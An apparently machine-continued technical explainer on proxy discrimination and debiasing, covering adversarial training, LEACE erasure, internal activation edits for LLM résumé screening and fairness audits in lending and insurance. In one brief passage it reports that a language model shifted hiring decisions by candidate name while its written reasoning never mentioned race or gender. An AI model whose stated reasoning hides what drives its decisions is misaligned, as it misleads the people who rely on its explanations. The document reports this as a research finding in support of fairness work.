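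If the third party does not know $\pi$, it can estimate it from an "anchor point", a set of inputs that identifies someone's true group with certainty. Among people with those inputs, the share labelled as that group is $\pi$. Zhang and colleagues train a model to predict the noisy label and take its highest predicted probability as the estimate. They warn that underestimating $\pi$ does more damage than overestimating it, especially when the labels are close to random. The invented lender has no anchor point, because even the disfavoured postcode is only 80% group 1. The highest probability would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the method would underestimate $\pi$ and overcorrect.

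## Removing group information from inside a neural network

The methods so far assume that the proxy is a column in a table or a line in a program, but a covering letter or a photograph has no such column. A neural network converts a letter, layer by layer, into a list of numbers called its internal representation, $h(x)$, and the network's last layer computes the score from those numbers. Vocabulary, spelling and hobbies may each shift many of the numbers slightly, and together these shifts can reveal the protected attribute, A. Zhang, Sang and Wang (2023) explain in *Fair Visual Recognition via Intervention with Proxy Features* that a developer cannot simply delete the features of a photograph that reveal gender, because they are entangled with features the task needs.

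A network can learn group information even when it is unrelated to the task. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on tweets to predict either the author's mood or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They used African-American English and Standard American English as stand-ins for Black and white authors, and balanced the data so that race was unrelated to either task. A second network, given only the first one's representation, predicted race with 64.5% accuracy in the mood task and 71.5% in the mention task, compared with 50% by chance. Lohaus and colleagues found that a gap penalty can strengthen such signals.

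### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training tries to keep the group out of the representation from the start. The network has an encoder $h$, which produces the representation, and a classifier $c$, which predicts the label from it. The developer adds an adversary, a second network that reads the representation and learns to predict A. The encoder and classifier learn to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(c(h(x)),Y\big)-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{adv}(h(x)),A\big).$$

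The minus sign means that the encoder's loss falls when the adversary's error rises. In practice, the developer implements this by putting a "gradient reversal" layer between the encoder and the adversary. Training adjusts each weight using a gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the error. The reversal layer passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient coming back by $-\lambda$, so the encoder's weights are adjusted to make the group harder for the adversary to predict.

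In the mood task, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50%, or chance level, and stayed there, but a new network could still recover some group information from the encoder's output. Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained this network, the attacker, with the same architecture as the adversary and on the same data. At a point where the adversary scored 49.0%, the attacker reached 56.0%. On tweets not used to train either network, an attacker reached 59.7%, and in the mention task it reached 63.1%.

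One likely reason is that the adversary trains against an encoder that keeps changing, while the attacker trains on a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out overfitting to the training data. They also found rarer words in the tweets for which attackers consistently identified the author's race, and the encoder had fewer chances to learn to neutralise those words.

Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn the main task. Removing information about race was harder when mood and race were correlated, as labels and groups usually are in lending or hiring. In that case, the attacker's accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five. Elazar and Goldberg advise developers never to rely on the adversary's own score, and to train a separate attacker, preferably on new data.

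Zhang, Sang and Wang propose a different approach, which resembles fitting a model with group membership as an input and then averaging over it. During training, they attach an artificial signal to each photograph, all zeros for one gender and all ones for the other. When the network makes decisions, every photograph gets 0.5 instead. For predicting blonde hair, this cut the average gap in correct predictions between men and women from 40.8 to 10.1 percentage points. For predicting "attractive", it cut the gap only from 26.1 to 24.1, because the network made little use of the artificial signal and kept using gender cues in the photograph. Their full method therefore also trains the network to rely on the artificial signal.

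### Erasing a direction

Linear concept erasure edits a trained network's representation without changing the network itself. The best-known version is *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which aims to stop linear predictors from recovering the group. A linear predictor multiplies the numbers in the representation by fixed weights and adds them up. *LEACE* proves that such predictors can learn nothing useful about the group if and only if every group has the same average representation.

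For two groups, let $\delta$ be the average representation of group 1 minus that of group 0, and let $\mu$ be the overall average. If the numbers in the representation are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the eraser is

$$r(h)=h-\frac{\delta^{\top}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\delta}\,\delta.$$

The fraction measures how far a person's representation lies along the direction that separates the groups, and the formula subtracts that amount. In general, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ also enters:

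$$r(h)=h-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta.$$

Among all edits that multiply the representation by a matrix and add a constant, this one equalizes the averages with the smallest mean squared change.

Suppose the invented lender now reads application letters, and its network has two internal signals, $h_1=M-P$ and $h_2=M+P$. Each mixes income with postcode, so deleting either would lose information about both. The score is $0.5+0.3h_1$, the same as before. The average of $(h_1,h_2)$ is (0.3, 0.7) in group 0 and (−0.3, 1.3) in group 1, which gives $\delta=(-0.6,0.6)$ and $\mu=(0,1)$. The signals are uncorrelated and both have variance 0.5, so the simpler formula applies.

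A steady earner in the disfavoured postcode has the representation (0, 2). The fraction is 0.6/0.72, or 5/6, and 5/6 of $\delta$ is (−0.5, 0.5). Subtracting that from the representation leaves (0.5, 1.5).

| Steady income (M) | Postcode (P) | Signals before | Signals after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1 | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.65 |
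| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 1 | (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.35 |

The postcode no longer affects the representation, and the lender approves every steady earner.

The same procedure gives the credit union a worse result. Its network has the same two signals and computes the score $0.5+0.15h_1+0.15h_2$, which equals $0.5+0.3M$. Its groups differ in income as well as postcode, and their averages of $(h_1, h_2)$ are (0.6, 1) and (−0.6, 1). The eraser removes whatever separates the groups' averages, legitimate or not, so it sets $h_1$ to zero for everyone and keeps $h_2$. The score becomes $0.5+0.15M+0.15P$, which rewards living in the disfavoured postcode and is the same score that a strong gap penalty produced.

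Equal averages do not guarantee equal error rates. In tests on four question-and-answer forums, *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) found that a linear eraser narrowed the gap in true positive rates on three, for example from 4.5 to 2.6 percentage points on Stack Overflow, but widened it from 6.0 to 7.3 points on SuperUser.

### Information that survives erasure

The classic warning about erasure comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. An early debiasing method computed a "gender direction" from pairs such as "he" and "she", then set every gender-neutral word's component along that direction to zero. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that this mostly hid the bias. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

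Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender associations and used a standard algorithm to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. After debiasing, the clusters still matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before. A classifier trained on 1,000 gendered words predicted the associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. They warned that a résumé classifier could still learn to favour men from the remaining associations.

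The early method took its direction from ten word pairs, not from the average difference between the words it was trying to neutralise, so even a linear classifier could still tell those words apart. The clustering result shows this, because this kind of clustering separates two clusters with a straight boundary. *LEACE* prevents linear classifiers from recovering the group on the data used to fit it, but a nonlinear classifier may still succeed. Suppose a signal is 0 for everyone in group 0, and −1 or +1 with equal probability in group 1. The averages are equal, yet squaring the signal identifies the group perfectly. The later layers of a neural network can perform such calculations, so erasing at one layer may not be enough. Belrose and colleagues also offer a version that erases at every layer in turn.

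Even linear information can survive among people with the same label. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this is unavoidable in most useful representations. Suppose that, among people with label $y$, both groups had the same average representation, $m_y$. The difference between the groups' overall averages would then be

$$\delta=(\pi_1-\pi_0)(m_1-m_0),$$

where $\pi_a$ is the share of group $a$ with the favourable label. Erasure makes $\delta$ zero. If the groups have different shares of favourable labels, $m_1$ must then equal $m_0$, so a linear reader can't predict the label either. To keep a linear signal for the task, the developer has to choose between hiding the group in the population as a whole and hiding it among people with the same label.

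He and colleagues applied *LEACE* to four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in the CelebA photographs. In all four models, the erased attribute could still be predicted among people with the same label. They point out that a linear classifier fitted to the same data as the erasure must score exactly at chance, so this common check doesn't show whether the erasure works on new data.

### Whether the network uses what it contains

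If a classifier can recover the group from the network's internal representation, the representation contains group information. The decision depends on how the last layer uses that information, and the credit union example shows that what the representation contains can differ greatly from what the last layer uses.

Before erasure, $h_1$ contains a good deal of information about the group. But changing an applicant's postcode moves $h_1$ and $h_2$ by the same amount in opposite directions, so the score doesn't change. After erasure, only $M+P$ remains, and it has the same distribution in both groups: 0 for 16% of applicants, 1 for 68% and 2 for 16%. No classifier, linear or not, can recover the group from it. But changing the postcode now reverses the decision for everyone without a steady income. A developer who tested only whether the group could be recovered would reject the original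 model and accept the erased one.

If no classifier can recover the group from the representation, decisions based on it satisfy demographic parity but may still rely on a proxy. Testing for this reliance requires an intervention, as it does with simpler models. In *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) do this for image networks by pairing each example with a version that differs only in the attribute being tested, then averaging the change in the prediction.

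Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, searched for the part of a language model's representation that carries race. They ran the model on two applicants, copied the suspected part from one run into the other, and checked whether the decision matched the one the model gave when they swapped the applicants' names. In Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, it matched up to 85% of the time. This is better evidence than being able to read race from the representation, because it shows that the signal can change the decision.

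In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found that a model's internal representation of candidates' expertise differed between groups, although its hiring decisions showed no significant gap. They located a direction that represents expertise by comparing the model's representations of sentences typical of experts and novices. Pushing Gemma-2-9B's representation away from expertise lowered its hiring rate from 78.4% to 52.7%. Changing candidates' names to suggest a different race or gender also shifted the representation along this direction, but hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. They suggest that such hidden differences could affect behaviour under other conditions, such as after further training.

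### Prompts and internal edits in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that a change of setting can expose a bias. They gave language models 111 real IT résumés and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the candidate's name, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

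These instructions seemed to work when the prompt had little other context, and the four open models Karvonen and Marks tested had racial gaps in interview rates of under 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta's page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models at the time, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three to reason before answering removed the gap. A gap reappeared when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That test used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

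The bias did not show in the models' written reasoning. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and it never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

For the open models, Karvonen and Marks compared these instructions with an edit to the internal numbers, or activations. The edit has four steps:

1. Run the model on short synthetic scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, and average its activations for each group at each layer.
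2. Take the difference between the two averages, divide each entry by that entry's standard deviation, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $u_d$ for race and another for gender.
3. Find the midpoint $b_d$ between the two groups' average positions along each direction.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation $v$ to the midpoint, at every word fragment and every layer:

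$$v'=v-\sum_{d\in\{\text{race, gender}\}}\big(\langle v,u_d\rangle-b_d\big)\,u_d.$$

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1 point. It does not guarantee erasure in the sense of *LEACE*, because the scaling in step 2 generally means $u_d$ no longer points along the difference between the groups' averages. Karvonen and Marks judged the edit by its effect on decisions, which is the more relevant test for an employer.

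General performance fell only slightly in most models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Setting the component to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

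Nguyen and Tan, writing two months earlier, had less success with smaller models. Their bias score measures how much decisions vary when the same applicant has an Asian, Black, Latino or white name, from 0 (no variation) to 50. Replacing each applicant's race signal with the average lowered Gemma 2B's score from 13.5 to 5.8 in university admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring. Deleting the signal lowered the score further in admissions. In hiring it lowered the score to 0, but only because the model rejected everyone. Some prompts against discrimination also made the model reject everyone, so a developer should check the acceptance rate alongside the bias score.

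Nguyen and Tan also found that the race signal did not transfer reliably. The signal learned from admissions worked in hiring, but when the applicant's profile was a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit cut acceptances from 41% to 4%. Because of this result, Karvonen and Marks took their directions from synthetic scenarios and tested them on real résumés. Their edit transferred well, but their models were about four to fourteen times as large, and they edited every layer and position instead of one. The two studies can't show which of these differences mattered.

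Later audits support the direction of the bias that Karvonen and Marks found, but they did not test the edit. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models on more than 24,000 paired applications each. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points. These gaps are much smaller than the largest ones Karvonen and Marks produced. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) studied 29 models across 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white ones and women 13% more often than men, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. The edit covers only race and gender, so an employer would need a separate direction and separate tests for disability.

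A general criticism of this research is that its tests are too easy. The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* examined SHIFT, another method of editing internal features, which its developers had tested on short biographies labelled by occupation. The post concludes that this dataset is too simple to judge such methods, and that later work, though promising, still uses fairly artificial settings. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge a similar limit in their own work, where prompts typically left out the detailed job descriptions that a real screening system would have.

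### When the application only implies the group

A model can still infer a candidate's group after names are removed. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested nine open models on 620 résumés without explicit identifying fields. The models identified the intended ethnic or cultural group 75.7% of the time on average, and always when the remaining cues were strong. With faint cues, the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models. Here too, the models could identify the group, but this had little effect on the outcome, as the scores they gave candidates differed very little between groups.

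*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found larger effects in anonymised résumés written for Singapore. Eighteen models inferred ethnicity from languages, and gender from hobbies and activities. They systematically favoured résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men over those associated with Malay and Indian women. Asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce the bias, and increased it in some models. A language model had written the résumés with deliberately noticeable cues, so the results show how susceptible the models are to such cues more than how large the bias is likely to be in practice.

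Karvonen and Marks also tested their edit using the candidate's college as an implied cue to race. They removed the names and added membership of an alumni technology network from either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black institutions. Across this test and one with a highly selective employer, racial gaps reached 7.6 points before the edit and typically stayed below 2.5 after it. A college also signals prestige and region, but the edit used directions learned from other data about race and gender, so its success suggests that the models were inferring race from the college.

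They did not test dialect, and success with names and colleges is weak evidence that the edit would work for dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, African American dialect, past conversations and explicit labels as signals of a user's group, and found that the choice of signal changes the conclusions about bias. In Nguyen and Tan's experiments, a race signal learned from names gave no clear advantage over averaging the whole layer when the prompt stated the applicant's race. An employer that screens covering letters could test dialect by submitting the same letter in Standard American and African-American English, with and without the edit, and comparing the decisions.

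## Which group disparities each correction removes

In the lending example, the whole gap between the groups comes from the postcode, which passes on the loan officers' prejudice. Real gaps often have several causes. The groups may differ in an input that everyone accepts as legitimate, such as income. The labels may be biased. The model may predict less accurately for one group, or the training data may contain too few of its members. A correction can remove one of these causes and leave the rest.

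| Cause of the gap | Adjusting scores or decisions by group | Gap penalty in a group-blind model | Removing proxy reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proxy carries past discrimination | Closes the chosen gap, but usually leaves the proxy's effect within each group, because the scores still contain it | Closes the gap, and weakens the proxy's effect if the model was marking people down for it | Removes the part of the gap that the proxy caused, because the proxy no longer moves the score |
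| A real difference in legitimate inputs | Closes the gap, because each group can have its own threshold | Closes the gap by rewarding inputs that indicate the group, because the model cannot see the group itself | Leaves the gap, because the legitimate input still counts, and can even widen it |
| Biased labels | Demographic parity ignores labels, so it still works. Equal opportunity and equalized odds build the bias in, because the labels define who deserved approval | The same, and training also rewards agreement with the biased labels | Removes only the bias that reaches the score through the proxy |
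| Worse prediction for one group | Equalizes error rates mostly by making decisions about other groups less accurate, because it adds no information | Helps if the inputs contain unused information about that group, and otherwise adds errors elsewhere | Doesn't help, and can hurt if the proxy also helped to predict that group's outcomes |
| Too little data on one group | Unreliable, because a handful of cases sets the group's threshold | Unreliable, because the model may close the gap only on its training data | Deletion needs no group data but adds none. Averaging over groups needs enough data to estimate outcomes in each |

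### Error rates measured against biased labels

The proxy-free rule in the lending example approves everyone with a steady income, which is half of each group, so demographic parity holds. However, its error rates, measured against the officers' past decisions, differ between the two groups.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Past approvals | 750 | 250 |
| Past approvals with a steady income | 450 | 200 |
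| True positive rate | 60% | 80% |
| Past refusals | 250 | 750 |
| Past refusals with a steady income | 50 | 300 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 40% |

The officers were stricter with group 1, so most of the few people they approved there had a steady income. A rule that approves steady earners matches 80% of those approvals. It also approves 300 steady earners in group 1 whom the officers refused, and each counts as a false positive.

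Relabelling group 1 by the standard the officers used for group 0 shows whether the rule or the labels cause the gap. Under that standard, 450 of group 1's steady earners and 300 of its other applicants would have the favourable label. The rule's true positive rate in group 1 would then be 60% and its false positive rate 20%, the same as in group 0. The gap therefore came from the labels, since the rule's decisions did not change.

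The answer would be different if the label accurately recorded repayment. The lender would then be making 300 bad loans in group 1 and only 50 in group 0, and the same error rates would be a reason to change the rule. The figures are identical in both situations, so telling them apart requires knowing how the labels were produced.

A lender that enforces equal opportunity using the officers' labels can end up favouring the same group the officers favoured. It could lower group 1's true positive rate on those labels to 60% by refusing a quarter of that group's steady earners, 125 people, at random. Measured by the even-handed labels, group 1's true positive rate would then be 45%, compared with 60% in group 0. Alternatively, the lender could raise group 0's true positive rate on the officers' labels to 80% by approving half of that group's applicants without a steady income. Group 0's approval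 rate would then be 75%, compared with 50% in group 1.

### Unequal incomes

Now suppose only 30% of group 1 has a steady income, but still 50% of group 0, and the distribution of postcodes is unchanged. The original group-blind model approves 40% of group 0 and 6% of group 1. The proxy-free rule approves 50% of group 0 and 30% of group 1, so removing the postcode's influence narrows the gap from 34 percentage points to 20.

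No rule based on income alone can do much better. If it approves people with a steady income with probability $q_1$ and everyone else with probability $q_0$, the gap is

$$(0.5q_1+0.5q_0)-(0.3q_1+0.7q_0)=0.2\,(q_1-q_0).$$

The gap is zero only if income makes no difference to the lender's decisions. To close the gap and still prefer steady earners, the lender has to use group membership. It could approve 200 of the 700 people in group 1 who lack a steady income, choosing them by lottery. Each of the 700 would have a 2 in 7 chance of approval, wherever they lived.

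A group-blind rule could close the gap only by favouring applicants from the disfavoured postcode, as the credit union's rule did under a strong gap penalty. For instance, it could approve all steady earners plus 43% of the people in the disfavoured postcode who have no steady income. Both groups would then have a 54% approval rate.

Error rates against the officers' labels are misleading here too, but this time they make the proxy-free rule look fairer than it is. Its true positive rates are 60% in group 0 and 63% in group 1, and its false positive rates are 20% and 22%, so it almost satisfies equalized odds. With even-handed labels, group 1's true positive rate would be 39% and its false positive rate 10%. The rule refuses the many group 1 members who would have deserved a loan despite having no steady income.

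### Two separate properties

The income rule never relies on the postcode, yet it satisfies demographic parity only when incomes are equal across groups. Proxy reliance depends on how a rule uses its inputs, whereas a group gap also depends on who applies. In *What is fair?*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) formalise this distinction in two results about insurance prices.

One definition of proxy discrimination compares two insurers with the same expected costs for every combination of inputs and protected attribute, the same mix of inputs and the same mix of groups. The insurers differ only in how the inputs relate to the attribute. A pricing method avoids proxy discrimination if it charges a given customer the same price at both. The hypothetical lender's original model fails this test because its postcode penalty would vanish if both groups were spread evenly over the two postcodes.

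Lindholm and colleagues prove that avoiding proxy discrimination doesn't guarantee demographic parity, equalized odds or predictive parity. Predictive parity means that, once the price is known, group membership adds no information about the outcome. In their counterexample, a customer's expected claims depend only on age, so the insurer gains nothing by inferring sex. But the men are ten years older on average and pay more, which violates demographic parity. Men's claims also vary more than women's at the same price, which violates predictive parity, and the example violates equalized odds as well.

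They also prove the converse, that demographic parity doesn't guarantee the absence of proxy discrimination. To keep the algebra short, they treat the protected attribute A as a continuous quantity. It and two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, all have mean 0 and variance 2, and each pair has covariance 1. The expected cost is $2X_1-3A$, so $X_2$ has no effect once $X_1$ and A are known. A group-blind model doesn't know A and uses its best guess, $(X_1+X_2)/3$:

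$$2X_1-3\cdot\frac{X_1+X_2}{3}=X_1-X_2.$$

This price uses $X_2$ only as a proxy for A. It still satisfies demographic parity, because both inputs are equally related to A and their difference is therefore unrelated to it. Averaging A out, as described earlier, removes the proxy reliance but creates a gap between groups, since the resulting price, $2X_1$, has a correlation of 0.5 with A.

A more lifelike example has health costs that rise with age. Women between 20 and 40 cost more because of possible pregnancies, men cost less than women at every age, and the women are ten years younger on average. The model in the paper gives these average prices:

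| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 47.5 | 35.0 |
| Group-blind price | 39.7 | 42.8 |
| Proxy-free price | 36.2 | 43.0 |

The group-blind model uses youth as a proxy for being a woman and charges young people more as a result. This raises women's average price and partly offsets the discount they get for being young. Without the inference, nothing offsets that discount, so the gap grows from about 3 to 7. Lindholm and colleagues find that when age and sex are very strongly correlated, the proxy-free price has a wider gap than either the group-blind price or the price that uses sex openly.

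In the smoking example from Lindholm and colleagues' earlier work on averaging, averaging narrows the gap instead. Women make up 44.8% of the policyholders and cause 53.6% of the claims. They pay 47.8% of the total under the group-blind price and 45.7% after averaging. Most smokers in the example are women, and smokers pay more regardless of gender, so inferring that a smoker is a woman adds to the gap. Removing proxy reliance narrows a gap when the inference and the legitimate inputs move a group's prices in the same direction, and can widen it when they move prices in opposite directions.

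### Group-aware corrections to legitimate differences

The health example also shows why a price adjustment can be hard to defend even if it closes the gap. A 30-year-old woman and a 50-year-old woman both have an expected cost of 50, the younger because of possible pregnancy and the older because of age. An adjustment that uses only price and sex must give both the same discount. Lindholm and colleagues object that the older woman's discount has nothing to do with pregnancy costs, which were the reason for the correction.

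An insurer can adjust the inputs instead. In one version, it adds five years to every woman's age and subtracts five from every man's, then sets prices using only the adjusted ages. Both sexes then have the same distribution of adjusted ages, and therefore of prices. A woman of 35 and a man of 45 pay the same, but a man and a woman who are both 40 don't, so the insurer is still using sex directly. The size of the shift also depends on the insurer's mix of customers, so a competitor with a different mix would have to give the same woman a different adjusted age.

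For these reasons, Lindholm and colleagues do not consider demographic parity a reasonable general requirement for insurance. They still want insurers to monitor group gaps, because a legitimate input may reflect past injustice. They give the example of night-time driving data, which may be linked to race through historical limits on where people could work and live. Steady incomes raise the same concern for the lender if employers discriminated against group 1.

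### Missing people and mislabelled people

Ceccon and colleagues flipped the disadvantaged group's favourable training labels, as described earlier. In other experiments, they removed members of that group from the training data. None of the models had a fairness correction. The table gives the gap in true positive rates on undamaged records, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset (protected attribute) | Undamaged data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels flipped |
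|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Adult (marital status) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| COMPAS (race) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Violent crime (ethnicity) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Folktables (race) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| German credit (age) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Chest X-rays (sex) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Skin images (skin type) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

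Removing 80% of the group from the training data made no statistically significant difference anywhere. In the Adult dataset, flipping 20% of women's favourable labels widened the gap as much as removing all women from the training data.

This is probably because inputs and outcomes are related in much the same way in both groups, so the model can learn the relationship from either. That wouldn't hold for a disease that looks different on dark skin, or for a kind of income that only one group has. The German credit and violent crime results also varied so much between runs that a moderate effect could have been missed. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They advise organisations with little data on a group to use that data for testing first.

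In six of the eight cases with a fifth of the labels flipped, training without the disadvantaged group produced a smaller gap than training with it. The difference was clearly larger than the variation between runs only for marital status in Adult. The invented lender is an extreme case of the same effect. A model trained on group 0 alone would learn the officers' rule for that group, $0.6+0.3M$, with no weight on the postcode. With the threshold still at 0.6, it would approve exactly the steady earners in both groups.

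Earlier results from these experiments showed that proxies determine how much biased labels affect a model's predictions. When Ceccon and colleagues deleted the input most correlated with marital status in Adult, the gaps in approval and true positive rates both shrank considerably. In Folktables, where race is hard to predict from the other inputs, deleting the strongest proxy had little effect.

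An organisation usually has no undamaged records to test on. If the test labels share the bias of the training labels, the model can look fair when it isn't. Ceccon and colleagues propose a warning sign that works without clean labels. It averages two differences:

- the model's AUC within the advantaged group, minus its AUC within the disadvantaged group;
- the chance that an advantaged person with a favourable label outranks a disadvantaged person with an unfavourable one, minus the chance with the groups swapped.

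For the invented lender's original model, the AUC is the same in both groups, but the chances of a correct ranking across groups are 79% and 50%, so the average gap is 0.14. In the experiments, this measure rose as the researchers flipped more labels, though barely on COMPAS. A high value does not prove that the labels are biased, because accurate labels can also produce one when the groups really differ.

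### When the model predicts one group less well

Suppose a different lender has accurate repayment records, and people repay if and only if they have a steady income. Half of each group has one. The lender's income data are correct for everyone in group 0 but wrong for one in five people in group 1, many of whom work for cash. The lender approves everyone with a recorded steady income. Approval rates are equal at 50%, and there is no proxy to remove. But the true positive rate is 100% in group 0 and 80% in group 1, and the false positive rates are 0% and 20%.

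An adjustment for equalized odds can't identify the misrecorded people in group 1. The version with the fewest errors equalizes error rates by making a fifth of the decisions in group 0 wrong, which helps nobody in group 1. A gap penalty has the same problem if recorded income is the only input.

The penalty on the difference in error rates could help if the lender also had a record of cash deposits. When group 1 is a small share of the training data, ordinary training may give deposits little weight, since they add no new information about anyone else. The penalty would increase that weight. Better income records would solve the problem for either kind of model, without a fairness correction.

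### Disparities within and across groups

Two groups can have equal rates even when a lender treats people within a group unequally. After the parity lottery, for example, the lender still refused the steady earners in group 0 who live in the disfavoured postcode, and no comparison between the groups would show this unequal treatment.

An auditor can also miss gaps by checking one protected attribute at a time. Suppose groups 0 and 1 are the same size and half of each are women. A lender approves 60% of the women and 40% of the men in group 0, but 40% of the women and 60% of the men in group 1. Each group has an approval rate of 50%, and so does each sex. A correction aimed at either attribute alone would have no gap to remove, although women in group 1 are 20 percentage points less likely to get a loan than women in group 0.

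The lender can treat the four combinations as four groups, with a threshold or a penalty term for each. But the groups quickly become small as more attributes are added. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. If 4,000 applicants were spread evenly among them, each combination would have 100 applicants, and an approval rate of 50% in any one of them would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

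Removing proxy reliance doesn't require a separate threshold for each combination of protected attributes, but its effects can also be uneven. When Lindholm and colleagues applied their measure of proxy discrimination to parts of a motor insurance portfolio, younger drivers of one ethnicity were among those most affected. If an insurer averages over ethnicity alone, its inputs can still act as proxies for sex or age. To prevent this, it would have to fit the model with every protected attribute, and with their interactions where they matter.

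Ceccon and colleagues didn't test any of this, since they divided people into two groups at a time. In the Folktables data, they put everyone who wasn't white into one group, which could conceal large differences between, say, Black and Asian people.

### A before-and-after report

A developer can judge a correction by comparing the group gaps and the proxy's influence in the original and corrected models, using the same test applicants. The table below makes this comparison for the lender with unequal incomes. Each cell gives the figure for group 0, then group 1. Influence means the average change in an applicant's chance of approval, in percentage points, when only the postcode changes.

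| Model | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Postcode's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original group-blind model | 40% / 6% | 48% / 13% | 16% / 4% | 50 / 30, against the disfavoured postcode |
| Original scores with group thresholds | 40% / 40% | 48% / 68% | 16% / 33% | 50 / 50, against the disfavoured postcode |
| Group-blind rule that rewards the postcode | 54% / 54% | 63% / 76% | 27% / 49% | 22 / 30, in favour of the disfavoured postcode |
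| Proxy-free rule | 50% / 30% | 60% / 63% | 20% / 22% | 0 / 0 |
| Proxy-free rule with a lottery in group 1 | 50% / 50% | 60% / 74% | 20% / 44% | 0 / 0 |

Three of the four corrections close the approval gap completely, so they rank equally on approval rates alone. Of these, only the lottery added to the proxy-free rule closes the gap without using the postcode. Group thresholds increase the postcode's influence in group 1 from 30 to 50 points. Every steady earner in that group now gets a loan, but people without a steady income, who are far more numerous, get one only if they live in the favoured postcode.

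Before looking at such a table, the lender should write down which inputs it accepts as legitimate, what the labels record, and how large a gap and how much proxy influence it will tolerate. It should then reject any model whose proxy influence exceeds the limit in either direction, even if the gap has closed. If the influence is acceptable but a gap remains, the lender has to find the cause. If the cause is a difference in income, it must decide whether to add a group-aware step. If the labels are suspect, it shouldn't treat the error rates in the table as decisive. If prediction is poor or data is scarce, it needs better records. The lender can accept the model once the gap is within its limit, or once it can explain the remaining gap and is prepared to defend it.

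Some inputs are both legitimate predictors and proxies for group membership, and a single figure for their influence would combine the two roles. *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) separates them. For two groups, the proxy part of an input's effect is how much the input changes the probability of belonging to group 1, multiplied by the difference in expected outcome between the groups. If the lender with unequal incomes deletes the postcode and retrains, a steady income adds 0.40 to the score. Of that, 0.30 is income's own effect under the officers' rule, and 0.10 is there because a steady income makes membership of group 1 less likely. In two insurance datasets, Abootalebi and colleagues found weak but systematic proxy effects related to gender. Reporting such a finding can show that an effect exists but is too small to justify a correction.

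Every figure also needs a margin of error. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* warns that the formula Huang and Hooker corrected can give companies a false pass. That formula treats related results as independent, and a before-and-after report could easily repeat the mistake because both models score the same applicants. The developer should base the margin of error on how much each applicant's result changes.

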